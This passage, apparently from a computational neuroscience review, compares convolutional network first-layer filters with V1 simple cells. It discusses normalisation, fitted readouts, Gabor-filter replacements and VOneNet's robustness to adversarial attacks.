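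The cat recordings that Priebe and Ferster review are evidence against multiplication of the LGN inputs. If the inputs were multiplied before they reached the cell body, a grating at right angles to the preferred orientation should hardly change the cell's average voltage, but such a grating clearly raises it. Multiplication could still roughly describe how the inputs affect the firing rate, since the voltage must pass a threshold before the cell fires.

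A sum followed by a steep output curve can closely resemble an AND. With an exponent of 4, within the range Priebe and Ferster give for cat cells, inputs of (1, 1) produce a response of $2^4=16$, while (1, 0) produces 1, or 6% as much. But an input of (2, 0) also produces 16, whereas a CORF cell would not respond, so the partly lit stripe that distinguishes units A and B would also distinguish this model from CORF.

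### Comparison with recorded cells

Azzopardi and Petkov limit the CORF model to static images and leave out inhibition from beyond the receptive field, so it can't reproduce a cell's preference for one direction of motion or the changes in its receptive field during the tenth of a second after a stimulus. Their gratings move in separate steps, and the model processes each position as a new still image.

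More importantly, none of these papers fits CORF to a neuron's recorded responses and then predicts that neuron's responses to new images. They compare curves by eye or match a summary statistic, such as the average for 52 cells. Azzopardi and Petkov's MATLAB code is public, so other researchers could try this, but they would first need a way to find the sub-units from recordings instead of from an example edge.

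Antolík, Hofer and colleagues (2016) put a related model through such a test in *Model Constrained by Visual Hierarchy Improves Prediction of Neural Responses*. Their model also begins with difference-of-Gaussians LGN units, but each unit in its two cortical layers adds its inputs in a weighted sum and applies a smooth version of rectification. They fitted the model to 260 neurons in mouse V1, using 1,260 to 1,800 natural images for each of three groups of cells, and tested it on 50 new images. The responses were firing rates estimated from calcium signals.

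The predictions had an average correlation of 0.47 with the responses, compared with 0.39 for a model built from a fixed set of wavelet filters and 0.29 for a linear-nonlinear model. But when Antolík and colleagues fitted their model to each neuron separately, the correlation fell to 0.30. For a single cell, then, an LGN stage followed by sums barely improved on the linear-nonlinear model, much as in Azzopardi and Petkov's appendix. Most of the full model's improvement came from assuming that neighbouring neurons share a small set of LGN inputs, which makes the model easier to fit with limited data.

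## Tests of network units against recorded neurons

Researchers can show a network unit the same gratings that physiologists show to animals and compare the responses directly. They can also use a layer of units to predict how recorded neurons respond to photographs. The second test is harder to interpret because a fitted formula combines the outputs of many units to make each prediction.

### What a first-layer unit does with gratings

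Suppose a grating at full contrast gives a first-layer unit a weighted sum of $L$, and the unit's bias is $-T$. At contrast $c$ the response is

$$r=\max(0,\;cL-T)$$

Above the threshold this is a straight line, so equal steps in contrast add equal amounts to the response. With $L=10$ and $T=2$, contrasts of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% give responses of 0.5, 3, 5.5 and 8. A simple cell's response levels off at high contrast, but no choice of weights or bias can make this line do so.

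A mask at right angles adds almost nothing to the weighted sum. For a Gabor filter with a symmetric centre, the sum for a perpendicular grating of the same spatial frequency is approximately

$$2e^{-2\pi^2(n_x^2+n_y^2)}$$

times the sum for the preferred grating, where $n_x$ and $n_y$ are Ringach's measures of the number and length of the stripes. If both are 0.5, this is 0.01%. If both are 0.25, which gives a broad, blob-like filter, it is about 17%.

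For a broad filter, the mask can raise or lower the response a little, depending on where its bars fall. Averaging over the mask's position removes any suppression. Suppose the preferred grating gives a sum of 3, and the mask adds 4 in one position and subtracts 4 in another. After rectification the responses are 7 and 0, with an average of 3.5, above the 3 without the mask. Since the mask's average effect on the sum is zero and rectification only raises negative sums to zero, the mask can't lower the average response.

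A first-layer unit can't show surround suppression either. As a patch of the preferred grating grows, its light bars cover more of the positive weights and its dark bars more of the negative ones, so the response rises. Once the patch covers the whole filter, enlarging it further doesn't change the response.

Hadji and Wildes draw the same conclusions about contrast and masks from the physiology. Units in the sparse-coding model of Zhu and Rozell pass the mask test, since they show cross-orientation suppression that is stronger for weak gratings, as in cats, but they fail the contrast test because their responses don't saturate.

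### Normalisation in AlexNet and later networks

AlexNet has an extra step that could change these predictions. After the first layer's rectification, local response normalisation divides each unit's output by a number that depends on neighbouring units. If $a_i$ is the rectified output of filter $i$ at some position in the image, the normalised output is

$$b_i=\frac{a_i}{\left(k+\alpha\sum_{j=i-2}^{i+2}a_j^2\right)^{\beta}}$$

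with $k=2$, $\alpha=10^{-4}$ and $\beta=0.75$. The sum covers five filters at the same position: filter $i$ itself and the two on either side of it in the network's list. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton chose the constants by testing them on held-out images, and found that the step lowered AlexNet's top-5 error rate by 1.2 percentage points.

With these constants, the pool matters only when activities are large. AlexNet works with pixel values on a scale of 0 to 255, so a filter's output can plausibly reach 100 or more. Suppose the mask excites one other filter in the pool:

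| Output for the preferred grating, before normalisation | Output of the filter that the mask excites | Normalised response without the mask | Normalised response with the mask | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 43.9 | 35.4 | 19% |
| 20 | 100 | 11.7 | 8.7 | 26% |
| 20 | 20 | 11.7 | 11.5 | 1% |

A strong mask therefore suppresses the response to a weak grating more than the response to a strong one, as it does in cats. But the difference is much larger in cats, where masks lowered firing rates by 89% for weak gratings and 29% for strong ones.

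The formula also makes the response saturate and then fall. If the filter is the only active one in its pool, raising its output from 100 to 200 raises the normalised response from 44 to its peak of 52. Raising the output further to 400 lowers the response to 46.

AlexNet's local response normalisation uses different pools from the divisive normalisation described by neuroscientists, although Hadji and Wildes treat the two as the same. The neuroscientists' pool covers a range of orientations and scales, while AlexNet's covers filters that are adjacent in an arbitrarily ordered list. If a mask strongly excites 8 of the other 95 filters, and the order is random, there is about a 70% chance that none of them is among a given filter's four neighbours. The mask then affects that filter only through the weighted sum. Because the pools are fixed from the start, training could arrange the neighbours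 more usefully, so only a test on the trained network would show how much suppression each unit has.

Most later networks dropped this step. *Generalizing biological surround suppression based on center surround similarity*, a study of AlexNet-style and VGG-style networks, replaced it with batch normalisation and calls such changes almost a new standard. The version of AlexNet in torchvision, a widely used software library, has no normalisation. Results reported for "AlexNet" may therefore come from a network with or without the normalisation pool.

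Batch normalisation can't take over the pool's role. In a trained network, it turns a weighted sum $x$ into

$$y=g\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}}+d$$

Everything on the right except $x$ is a stored constant, because the mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ come from the training images. The step only rescales and shifts $x$, which changing the filter's weights and bias would also do. If the mask leaves $x$ unchanged, $y$ stays the same too. Layer normalisation, which transformers use, calculates its mean and variance from the current image, so a mask can change a unit's response even when it leaves that unit's $x$ unchanged.

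### Mask and size tests on networks

Burg, Cadena and colleagues (2021), in *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, ran mask tests on networks that they had trained to predict the responses of macaque V1 neurons. The recordings, from 166 neurons, came from Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*. Burg and colleagues compared:

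- a model with one layer of 32 rectified filters, whose outputs each model neuron adds up with non-negative weights
- the same model with learned divisive normalisation across the filters
- an ordinary network with three convolutional layers

For each model neuron, Burg and colleagues found the Gabor pattern that excited it most, added the same pattern turned by 90 degrees, and averaged the response over the second pattern's phase. The one-layer model showed almost no suppression, as expected from the argument about averaging. In the model with normalisation, the responses of about half the neurons fell by at least 10% at some combination of contrasts. The three-layer network also showed suppression, but in fewer neurons. It has no explicit division, so they think its deeper layers approximate division.

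Its first-layer filters were much like those of the normalisation model, with Gabor-like and blob-like patterns. Models with similar first-layer filters can therefore respond differently to crossed patterns. The suppression figures are only for the models. The 166 neurons were recorded responding to photographs and textures, so nobody knows how they would have responded to the masks.

Burg and colleagues also found that each filter was normalised more strongly by filters with similar preferred orientations, which contributed about 1.5 times as much as those whose preferred orientations differed from its own by at least 45 degrees. Textbook versions of the model weight all orientations equally, and forcing the model to do so made its predictions slightly worse.

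The composition of the pool seems to matter a great deal. In *Inhibition benefits neural system identification*, Deng, Ding and colleagues (2026) added subtraction or division to a two-layer network trained on neurons in mouse V1. Both operations increased surround suppression, but neither helped the network learn cross-orientation suppression, probably because each operation worked within a single feature map, where every unit has the same filter at a different position. A perpendicular mask barely excites these units, so it adds little to the subtraction or division.

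Deng and colleagues also found that most first-layer filters in the ordinary network were noisy, whereas subtraction or division produced many that resembled Gabor functions, blobs or centre-surround fields. But subtraction improved predictions of the neurons' responses only modestly, and division made no significant difference. Whether a network has Gabor-shaped filters is therefore a poor guide to how well it predicts V1.

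Networks trained to classify photographs can also show surround suppression without special circuitry. *Generalizing biological surround suppression* found it in AlexNet-style and VGG-style networks, where it depended on how similar the surround was to the centre. An image region outside a first-layer filter can't affect that filter's output, so this suppression must come from later layers. The strength of the effect also depends on the test settings. *Recurrent networks improve neural response prediction* (2021) used gratings of 30% contrast, partly because that value brought the average suppression closest to published recordings, so the agreement on the average is partly a result of that choice.

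*State-of-the-art DNN models of primary visual cortex only partially predict results* (Prokop, 2026) describes a replication of many classical V1 experiments on a leading model of macaque V1, which had been trained on responses to natural images. The model reproduced several trends, including surround suppression and a stronger response to black than to white. But the effects and the variation between model neurons were often several times smaller than in real neurons. A model can therefore predict responses to natural images accurately and still mispredict responses to gratings.

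### Predicting neurons from the layers of VGG-19

Cadena and colleagues used VGG-19, a network trained to classify photographs, to predict the responses of neurons. They recorded from two awake macaques while showing 1,450 photographs and 5,800 synthetic textures based on them, each for 60 milliseconds. They kept the 166 neurons for which the image accounted for at least 15% of the variance in the response.

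They then fed the same images through VGG-19 and took the outputs $\Phi(x)$ of one layer at a time. For each neuron they fitted a set of weights $w$, called a readout, so that the predicted firing rate was

$$r(x)=\exp\left(w\cdot\Phi(x)+b\right)$$

The score is the fraction of explainable variance that the model explains. Explainable variance excludes variation in a neuron's responses to repeats of the same image, so a perfect model would score 100%.

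The first layer explained 31%. The score rose with each layer up to the fifth, which explained 51.6%, and then declined. Cadena and colleagues also tested a bank of Gabor filters that included complex-cell responses, which explained 45.6%, and an ordinary linear-nonlinear model, which explained 16.3%. They concluded that V1 is several nonlinear steps away from the image and that neuroscientists should revise the view of V1 as a bank of Gabor filters.

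The linear-nonlinear model scored poorly partly because few of the recorded neurons were simple cells. Only 16% passed the cut-off for simple cells that Cadena and colleagues used when comparing them with complex cells. A single weighted sum can't describe a complex cell, and Burg and colleagues attribute the model's score of 16.3% to this. So the low average doesn't mean that the model describes simple cells this badly. But the networks' advantage over the Gabor bank was no smaller for simple cells than for complex ones, so the Gabor bank must be missing something in both.

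### Filter size and image size

VGG-19's filters are only 3 pixels wide, so the region of the image that affects a unit grows from layer to layer. Cadena and colleagues scaled their images so that 224 pixels covered 6.4 degrees of visual angle. At that scale, a first-layer unit covers about 0.09 degrees and a fifth-layer unit covers 0.68 degrees, roughly the size of the neurons' receptive fields. The fifth layer might predict the neurons' responses best because its units cover regions of the right size.

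To address this problem, Cadena and colleagues repeated the test with images 0.67 and 1.5 times the original size. The best layer shifted towards the one with receptive fields of the right size. But the fifth layer at the original size still had the highest score overall, with the fourth layer on smaller images only slightly behind.

Miao and Tong (2023), in *Convolutional neural network models of neuronal responses in macaque V1*, argued instead that V1 processing involves only limited nonlinearity. Their earlier conference abstract, *How many non-linear computations are required for CNNs* (2022), describes the test. They replaced VGG-19 with AlexNet, whose first-layer filters are 11 pixels wide, and found that AlexNet's first layer predicted V1 better than its later layers. When they shrank the images given to VGG-19, the layer that best predicted V1 moved steadily earlier. A modified AlexNet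 matched VGG-19's best predictions after just a few nonlinear steps.

Other studies on the same 166 neurons also suggest that V1 needs fewer steps than VGG-19's fifth layer implies:

| Model | Explainable variance explained | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-nonlinear model | 16.3% | Cadena and colleagues |
| VGG-19, first layer | 31% | Cadena and colleagues |
| One convolutional layer trained on the neurons | 34.5% | Cadena and colleagues |
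| Gabor bank with complex-cell responses | 45.6% | Cadena and colleagues |
| One convolutional layer, trained again | 46.6% | Burg and colleagues |
| One convolutional layer with divisive normalisation | 49.6% | Burg and colleagues |
| Three convolutional layers trained on the neurons | 49.8% | Cadena and colleagues |
| VGG-19, fifth layer | 51.6% | Cadena and colleagues |
| Three convolutional layers, trained again | 52.3% | Burg and colleagues |
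| Two convolutional layers with a simpler readout | 56% | *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* |

The gap between one-layer and three-layer models was 15.3 percentage points for Cadena and colleagues but 5.7 for Burg and colleagues, so model design and training probably account for much of the original gap. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* found no gain from using four layers instead of two. On mouse neurons, it attributed the advantage of its shallow networks over earlier networks mainly to readouts that pooled over a larger area, so depth and pooling can partly substitute for each other.

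The type of image matters too. In *Convolutional neural network models of V1 responses to complex patterns*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues fitted networks to the responses of macaque neurons to artificial shapes instead of photographs. The networks fit these responses better than Gabor-based models did, mainly because of thresholding and convolution. According to *Complexity and diversity in sparse code priors improve receptive field characterization*, adding layers didn't improve the fit to this dataset.

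The exchange settles that a layer's number in VGG-19 does not measure how many nonlinear steps V1 takes. Receptive fields grow with the number of steps in the network, and changing the image size changes which layer matches V1 best. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, a study of a later visual area, therefore fits image size with the rest of the model. It notes that even if a neuron and a network unit computed the same function, researchers would have trouble finding the match at the wrong image size.

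Both sides agree that networks predict V1 better than traditional Gabor models. The AlexNet result also supports the view that its striped filters are useful for describing V1. But the prediction comes from the whole first layer and a fitted readout, so it doesn't show that any single filter responds like a simple cell.

### What the readout can do

A readout can build responses that none of the units has. Suppose a layer contains four Gabor filters at the same place, with phases of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. As a grating of phase $\varphi$ slides past, each unit's output rises and falls between 0 and 1. If the readout adds the four outputs, the total is

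$$|\cos\varphi|+|\sin\varphi|$$

which stays between 1 and 1.41. This is a reasonable imitation of a complex cell, made from a layer that contains no complex cells.

A readout can also undo a nonlinearity. Subtracting the outputs of two filters of opposite sign restores the weighted sum, as push-pull inhibition does. A readout can combine many such sums from VGG-19's 3-by-3 filters into a much larger receptive field, so the first layer could predict a simple cell even though none of its filters is big enough to cover the cell's stripes.

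The readouts in these studies have enough parameters to do this. For the fifth layer, Cadena and colleagues fitted 25,601 parameters per neuron. They used penalties to keep most of the weights small, and on average 20 of the 256 feature maps held 82% of the total squared weight. Without the penalties, the score fell from 52% to 33%. This drop is almost as large as the difference between the fifth layer's score and the first layer's, so a layer's score depends heavily on the readout as well as on the units.

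*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* used the first layer of ConvNeXt, a more recent network, to model 453 macaque V1 neurons, with a readout fitted to each neuron. For 443 of them, the model's predictions had a correlation above 0.4 with the neuron's average response. This is a good reason to use the model as a stand-in for the neurons, but it isn't evidence that the layer's units are like V1 cells.

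### Comparing single units with single neurons

A stricter comparison leaves out the readout and treats each unit as one neuron. In 2021 neuroscientists did this with 13 networks, including AlexNet, VGG and ResNet. They assumed four image sizes and tried several layers of each network, which gave 736 candidate models of V1. They repeated published experiments on randomly chosen units and checked whether properties such as orientation tuning, preferred spatial frequency and receptive-field size had the same distribution as in macaque V1. They adjusted only one scale and one offset per model, to convert the units' outputs to firing rates.

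Each candidate got a score averaged over 22 properties in seven groups. A score of 1 means that the candidate's distributions differ from the recordings no more than repeated samples of neurons would. The best candidate scored 0.81. For every property, at least one candidate scored above 0.9, but no candidate did so for all 22. For some pairs of properties, candidates that matched one well tended to do worse on the other.

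A classical model scored 0.90, higher than every network. It consisted of Gabor filters with parameters based on recordings, followed by simple-cell and complex-cell responses and divisive normalisation. The Gabor bank that Cadena and colleagues had used scored 0.70, lower than many of the networks. The gap between the two Gabor models' scores is larger than the gap between the better one and the best network. "The Gabor model" is therefore too vague a description for a fair comparison with networks, because the score depends so much on the choice of filters and the steps after them.

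The classical model clearly did best on the distributions of properties, but it had an advantage there, since its designers based it on the same kind of measurements that the test used. In a separate test of how well the models predicted 102 neurons' responses to textures and noise, it averaged 0.40, compared with 0.36 for the best ordinary network and 0.43 for a ResNet trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to its images.

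*Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* also found that hand-designed models explained V1 responses better than learned ones. It suggests this is largely because the learned models in its comparison had one layer of 11-by-11 filters, which limits the size of their receptive fields.

The list of 22 properties includes surround suppression but omits cross-orientation suppression and the way responses change with contrast. A plain rectified filter would fail on both omitted properties, so a high score on the list doesn't rule out the best-documented differences between first-layer filters and simple cells.

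The same study found that networks with a more V1-like layer also made errors more like people's when recognising objects, with a correlation of 0.79 across 52 models. But the score for orientation tuning alone was negatively correlated with how closely the networks' errors matched people's. If oriented filters explained the link between V1 and recognition, we would expect a positive correlation.

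### Patterns that no single Gabor function describes

For a linear-nonlinear unit whose response rises with its weighted sum, the most exciting image of a given total contrast is a copy of its filter, because any other image with that contrast gives a smaller sum. If a neuron responds most to an image that looks nothing like its receptive-field map, the linear-nonlinear model is wrong for that neuron.

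In *Characterisation of nonlinear receptive fields of visual neurons by convolutional neural network*, Ukita, Yoshida and Ohki (2019) trained a network to predict a cell's responses to natural images, then adjusted an image until the predicted response was as large as possible. They first tested the method on simulated cells, whose true response functions they knew.

In 2019 Walker and colleagues applied the same idea to mouse V1. They trained a network on the responses of thousands of neurons, generated the image that should excite each neuron most, and showed these images to the mice while recording from the same neurons. The neurons responded more strongly to these images than to control stimuli, so the images can't just be quirks of the network. Many contained corners, curved strokes or checkerboard-like patterns, which no single Gabor function can describe.

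Recordings from macaques provide similar evidence. *Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a poster by Gao, Wang and colleagues on 1,689 V1 neurons from three awake animals. Each animal saw 30,000 to 50,000 photographs, and networks with four convolutional layers predicted the neurons' responses to 1,000 others with an average correlation of about 0.53. The images that the networks predicted would excite the neurons most included curves, corners, textures and eye-like shapes as well as ordinary stripes.

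Gao and colleagues sorted the model neurons by their responses to artificial shapes. They counted a neuron as selective for complex patterns only if every shape that produced more than half of its maximum response was a curve, corner, cross or ring. Most neurons appeared to be tuned to oriented bars and edges when training data were limited, but a larger share met the criterion for complex patterns when the model was trained on more data. In one example, the preferred image changed from an edge to a curve as the dataset grew. Some cells that look like Gabor filters in a short experiment might therefore prove more complex in a longer one.

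Reverse correlation on the trained networks failed to recover the complex patterns, even with 5 million white-noise images. A Gabor-like map from this method therefore doesn't show that the neuron prefers a Gabor-like image.

These results are better evidence about V1 as a whole than about simple cells. Both the mouse and the macaque datasets used two-photon imaging, which mostly records from the upper layers of the cortex, where, as Cadena and colleagues note, cells tend to be more complex. The macaque patterns also come from models, and the poster doesn't report showing the generated images to the monkeys. Still, the results make it hard to treat V1 as only a bank of Gabor filters.

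Even a neuron that responds most strongly to a Gabor pattern isn't necessarily a Gabor filter. Unit B multiplies its two inputs, which must both be positive, and responds most when they are equal, so its best image is the same as that of unit A, which adds them. Optimised images can reveal some departures from the linear-nonlinear model, but not this one.

The shape of a neuron's receptive field can be far from a full description of its response. In the minimodel study, mouse neurons had Gabor-like linear receptive fields, but a linear-nonlinear model explained only 31% of the explainable variance, compared with 71% for a network with two convolutional layers. Image size also matters. Lin and colleagues found that the region inside the receptive field accounts for most of a neuron's overall tuning, but that a model also needs the surroundings to identify the images that excite the neuron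 most.

### Second-layer units that resemble complex cells

In InceptionV1, some units in the second layer respond to an edge at a particular angle but are fairly indifferent to its exact position and to which side is light. Interpretability researchers call them complex Gabor detectors, after the complex cells of V1. Each has positive weights from several first-layer filters with similar orientations, including pairs of opposite sign. If a filter's weighted sum is $x$, adding the rectified outputs of the pair gives

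$$\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)=|x|$$

so swapping light and dark makes no difference. Filters with other phases fill in the positions where $x$ is close to zero. Between the two layers, the network also takes the largest output within each small neighbourhood, which adds some tolerance to shifts.

This is close to Hubel and Wiesel's tentative scheme for complex cells. The network's weights can be read directly, so we can be certain that these units combine their inputs in this way, but that does not establish whether they respond like complex cells.

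Physiologists usually classify a cell by showing it a drifting grating and dividing the part of the response that follows the grating's rhythm by the average response. A ratio above 1 means that the cell is simple, and a ratio below 1 means that it is complex. Suppose a second-layer unit gives one filter a weight of 1 and the opposite filter a weight of $q$. If neither filter has a bias, the ratio is

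$$\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{1-q}{1+q}$$

With $q=0$ the ratio is 1.57, so the unit is simple. The ratio drops below 1 once $q$ exceeds about 0.22, and it reaches 0, the value for a perfect complex cell, when $q=1$ and the weights are equal. The response of that equal-weight unit, $|x|$, still falls to zero twice in every cycle of the grating, so it depends strongly on position. To distinguish the unit from a cell whose response stays steady, an experimenter has to look at the response over the whole cycle as well as the ratio.

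In the minimodels, which are trained on recorded neurons, much of the tolerance comes from the readout, where the model pools over nearby positions, rather than from the second layer. The minimodel study measured how consistently each stage responded to different pieces of the same texture. In both mouse and monkey models, consistency increased mainly at the readout, not gradually from layer to layer. Neurons whose models pooled over a wider area also tended to respond more consistently. Layers therefore match cell types only loosely, even in networks that predict V1 well, because the step that makes a model neuron tolerant may be part of the readout, which a list of the network's filters doesn't include.

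## Replacing or altering the first layer

If learned filters did everything simple cells do, replacing them with a good model of simple cells should barely change how a network behaves. Engineers have tried many such replacements, mostly to build better networks rather than to test the comparison with V1. Some change only the weights, by forcing the filters to be Gabor functions. Others also change what happens after the weighted sum.

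If replacing or altering the first layer changes a network's behaviour, the old and new layers differ in some way that matters to later layers. Unchanged behaviour is weaker evidence that they are equivalent, because the later layers usually retrain and can compensate. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is especially insensitive to such differences: Chowers and Weiss found that deep networks do almost as well on CIFAR-10 with a random first layer. Noisy or otherwise unusual images are more likely to reveal a difference.

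### Gabor filters in place of learned ones

*Gabor Filter Assisted Energy Efficient Fast Learning Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) describes a small network that uses six fixed 5-by-5 Gabor filters, oriented 30 degrees apart, instead of six learned filters. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.09% to 98.47%, but the number of errors rose by about two thirds.

*Gabor filter incorporated CNN for compression* (2021) comes closer to a direct test because it starts from trained networks. It enlarged the first-layer filters of VGG-16 and ResNet-20 from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 pixels, replaced the trained filters with their Gabor fits, and retrained the networks without losing accuracy. The filters stayed close to the fits even when retraining could change each weight freely. So Gabor filters are at least good enough for these networks, though retraining tends to change weights little when they already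 work well.

In *Evaluating Convolutional Neural Networks via measuring similarity of their first-layer filters*, Filus, Domańska and Klamka (2024) replaced each trained filter with the most similar one from a large bank of Gabor functions. Their code, *Replacing the CNN first-layer filters with the Gabor filters* (2022), also generates an equally large bank of random filters as a baseline. This baseline matters most for small filters. The best match among 10,000 random patterns typically has a cosine similarity (1 means an identical shape) of about 0.92 to a given 3-by-3 filter, but only about 0.33 to an 11-by-11 one. A network with 3-by-3 filters might therefore keep working after the replacement because the bank is large, even if its filters are not Gabor-like.

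Alekseev and Bobe (2019), in *GaborNet*, let training adjust the frequency, orientation, phase and envelope width of each filter, but kept it a Gabor function throughout. They compared this layer with an ordinary one on three datasets:

| Dataset | Approximate number of images | Test accuracy, ordinary layer | Test accuracy, Gabor layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs vs Cats | 25,000 | 72.6% | 79.2% |
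| AffectNet (facial expressions) | 250,000 | 62.9% | 64.0% |
| ImageNet, with AlexNet | 1.2 million | 56.7% | 56.0% |

Alekseev and Bobe suggest that the Gabor layer didn't help on ImageNet because its images contain fewer Gabor-like features. This seems inconsistent with the striped filters that AlexNet learns from the same images. A simpler explanation is that the constraint gives the network a filter shape it would otherwise have to learn, which helps less when there is plenty of data. However, the three experiments used different networks, so dataset size may not fully explain the results. *Gabor Filters as Initializers for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) also reports better accuracy on several datasets when Gabor functions are used only as starting weights.

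Morita and Okuno (2026), in *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs*, put fixed Gabor filters in front of whole networks, which kept their own first layers. They photographed ten objects on a turntable from four distances, trained each network on one distance and tested it on the other three. The average accuracies were:

| Network | No Gabor filters | One phase | Two phases | Two phases, each at its own scale |
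|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% | 68.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 87.4% | 86.4% | 87.6% | 88.9% |
| ResNet18 | 92.1% | 88.2% | 91.1% | 94.4% |

Gabor filters helped AlexNet in every version, but Morita and Okuno found no significant difference for the two deeper networks. For ResNet18, the choice of Gabor filters mattered more than whether any were used. The best and worst banks differed by 6.2 points, while the best bank beat the network without Gabor filters by only 2.3. Morita and Okuno also rectified the filters' output, but this discarded nothing because they passed on the positive and negative parts separately.

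In *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation*, Evans, Malhotra and Bowers (2021) found larger benefits on unusual images. Fixed banks of Gabor filters made networks more tolerant of noise and better at recognising objects in types of image they had not seen in training. This suggests that the banks are not equivalent to ordinary learned filters, but a fixed bank differs from a learned layer in more than shape. It can't adapt to quirks of the training images, and it passes on only the spatial frequencies its designers chose.

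### Removing the rectifier

The step after the filter can matter as much as the filter. In *Object recognition in primates*, Quaia and Krauzlis used fixed filters followed by a linear classifier (a weighted sum and a threshold) to distinguish faces from other objects. They shifted the images, shrank them by up to half and rotated them. With rectified Gabor filters and rotations of up to 45 degrees, the classifier was right 89% of the time on a grey background and 82% on blurred scenes.

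Adding up the four phases to imitate complex cells made little difference. Replacing the Gabor filters with round, rectified LGN-like ones lowered performance by as much as 20%. Keeping the Gabor filters but removing the rectifier made the V1 model perform even worse than the LGN model.

Without the rectifier, the filters and the classifier are both linear, so they merge into a single grid of weights on the pixels. The model then has a single face template for all positions, sizes and angles. Such a model can fail even at a simple task, such as distinguishing light and dark lines from a blank patch. Suppose a filter outputs 1 for a light line, −1 for a dark line and 0 for a blank patch. No threshold on a multiple of that output can separate both lines from the blank patch. Rectifying the outputs of two filters with opposite signs and adding them gives 1, 1 and 0, so a threshold of 0.5 works.

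The Gabor shape does little for this task by itself. It does matter once a rectifier is added, since the rectified Gabor filters clearly outperformed the round ones, although there were also eight times as many of them. Quaia and Krauzlis call both the filter and the nonlinearity critical. The result separates the shape of a filter from its response function, but it doesn't show a difference between networks and V1 cells, because an ordinary first layer with ReLU also has a rectifier.

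### VOneNet

VOneNet, introduced in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), is the best-known attempt to put a fuller model of V1 into a network. Dapello, Marques and colleagues built it after finding that, across 30 existing networks, the better a network predicted the responses of macaque V1 neurons, the better it resisted white-box attacks, with a correlation of 0.85. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the network's own weights to find tiny pixel changes that cause errors. One type of attack the researchers used changed no pixel by more than 1/255 of the brightness range.

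VOneNet replaces the first block of a standard network with a fixed model of V1 and trains the rest as usual. The V1 model has three stages:

- Gabor filters, with orientations, frequencies, sizes and shapes drawn at random from distributions measured in V1.
- Output functions for 256 simple-cell and 256 complex-cell channels. Simple cells use ordinary rectification. Complex cells combine the squared outputs of two filters whose phases differ by 90 degrees, so their response to a drifting grating stays steady.
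- Random noise with a variance equal to the unit's activity, roughly as in real neurons.

Dapello and colleagues scaled the average response to 0.324 spikes, the level they took from V1 recordings for a 25-millisecond window. At that level, the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.324}\approx0.57$, nearly twice the average response.

They then removed or changed one component at a time and retrained the network after each change. The table gives ImageNet accuracies calculated from their reported differences. The corrupted images cover 15 types of damage, such as noise, blur and fog.

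| Network | Clean images | White-box attacks | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| VOneNet version of ResNet50 | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| Without noise | 74.3% | 20.5% | 41.5% |
| Without complex cells | 72.5% | 46.6% | 40.6% |
| Without simple cells | 69.6% | 49.1% | 35.2% |
| Without high-frequency filters | 67.0% | 47.3% | 41.9% |
| Without low-frequency filters | 71.8% | 49.5% | 39.3% |
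| Gabor parameters drawn uniformly | 71.2% | 51.5% | 38.9% |

VOneNet gains nearly 35 points against attacks but only 1.2 points on corrupted images. Without the noise, about 4 of the 35 points remain. But adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet50 after its first block produced less than half of VOneNet's total improvement on attacked and corrupted images, so the noise works better in combination with the V1 features. When Dapello and colleagues trained a network with the noise but switched it off during the attack, more than half of the gain against attacks remained, so much of the noise's effect comes through training.

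VOneNet predicts V1 responses about equally well with and without noise, but its accuracy under attack differs by about 30 points. This also undermines the most natural reading of the original correlation, that resembling V1 makes a network robust. Dapello and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the relationship between V1 similarity and robustness is far from resolved.

VOneNet is also only an indirect test of the simple-cell comparison. Its simple cells are rectified Gabor filters, so apart from the noise they have the same form as first-layer units with ReLU. They lack response saturation and cross-orientation suppression, so VOneNet's gains can't show what those properties would contribute. The network differs from an ordinary one mainly in its noise, complex cells, frozen weights and more varied filters.

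### The same shape in different proportions

In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) isolated the effect of the filters by building two versions of VOneNet without the noise. Both had 512 fixed channels, the same Gabor formula and the same output functions. They sampled the Gabor parameters from V1 data in one version, and sampled each parameter uniformly and independently from the same range in the other.

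The networks were trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset with smaller pictures. On corrupted images, the version with V1 parameters was 7.85% more accurate than an ordinary ResNet18, in relative terms. The uniform version was 8.72% less accurate than the V1 version, which puts it at or slightly below the ordinary network. So the fixed Gabor filters gave an advantage only when their mixture of parameters came from V1.

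This result agrees better with an earlier study than the two papers' summaries suggest. Dapello and colleagues found no significant overall loss from uniform sampling, but their overall score combined corrupted images with white-box attacks, where the noise accounts for most of the improvement. On corrupted images alone, uniform sampling removed 1.1 points of VOneNet's 1.2-point gain.

The comparison also rules out frozen weights as a sufficient explanation, at least in this setting, since both versions had them. It is less conclusive about spatial frequency. To see which filters influenced later layers most, Barbulescu and colleagues multiplied the number of filters of each type by their average activity and by the size of their weights in the next layer. In the uniform version, very small filters tuned to very high frequencies had too much influence, and V1 has few such cells.

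Barbulescu and colleagues argue that the V1 version isn't simply blurring the image, because it has about as many high-frequency filters as the uniform version and does slightly better on clean images. But two models with the same number of high-frequency filters can pass on different amounts of high-frequency signal, and removing VOneNet's high-frequency filters improved its accuracy on corrupted images. A better balance of frequencies could therefore explain at least some of the benefit.

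### Push-pull layers

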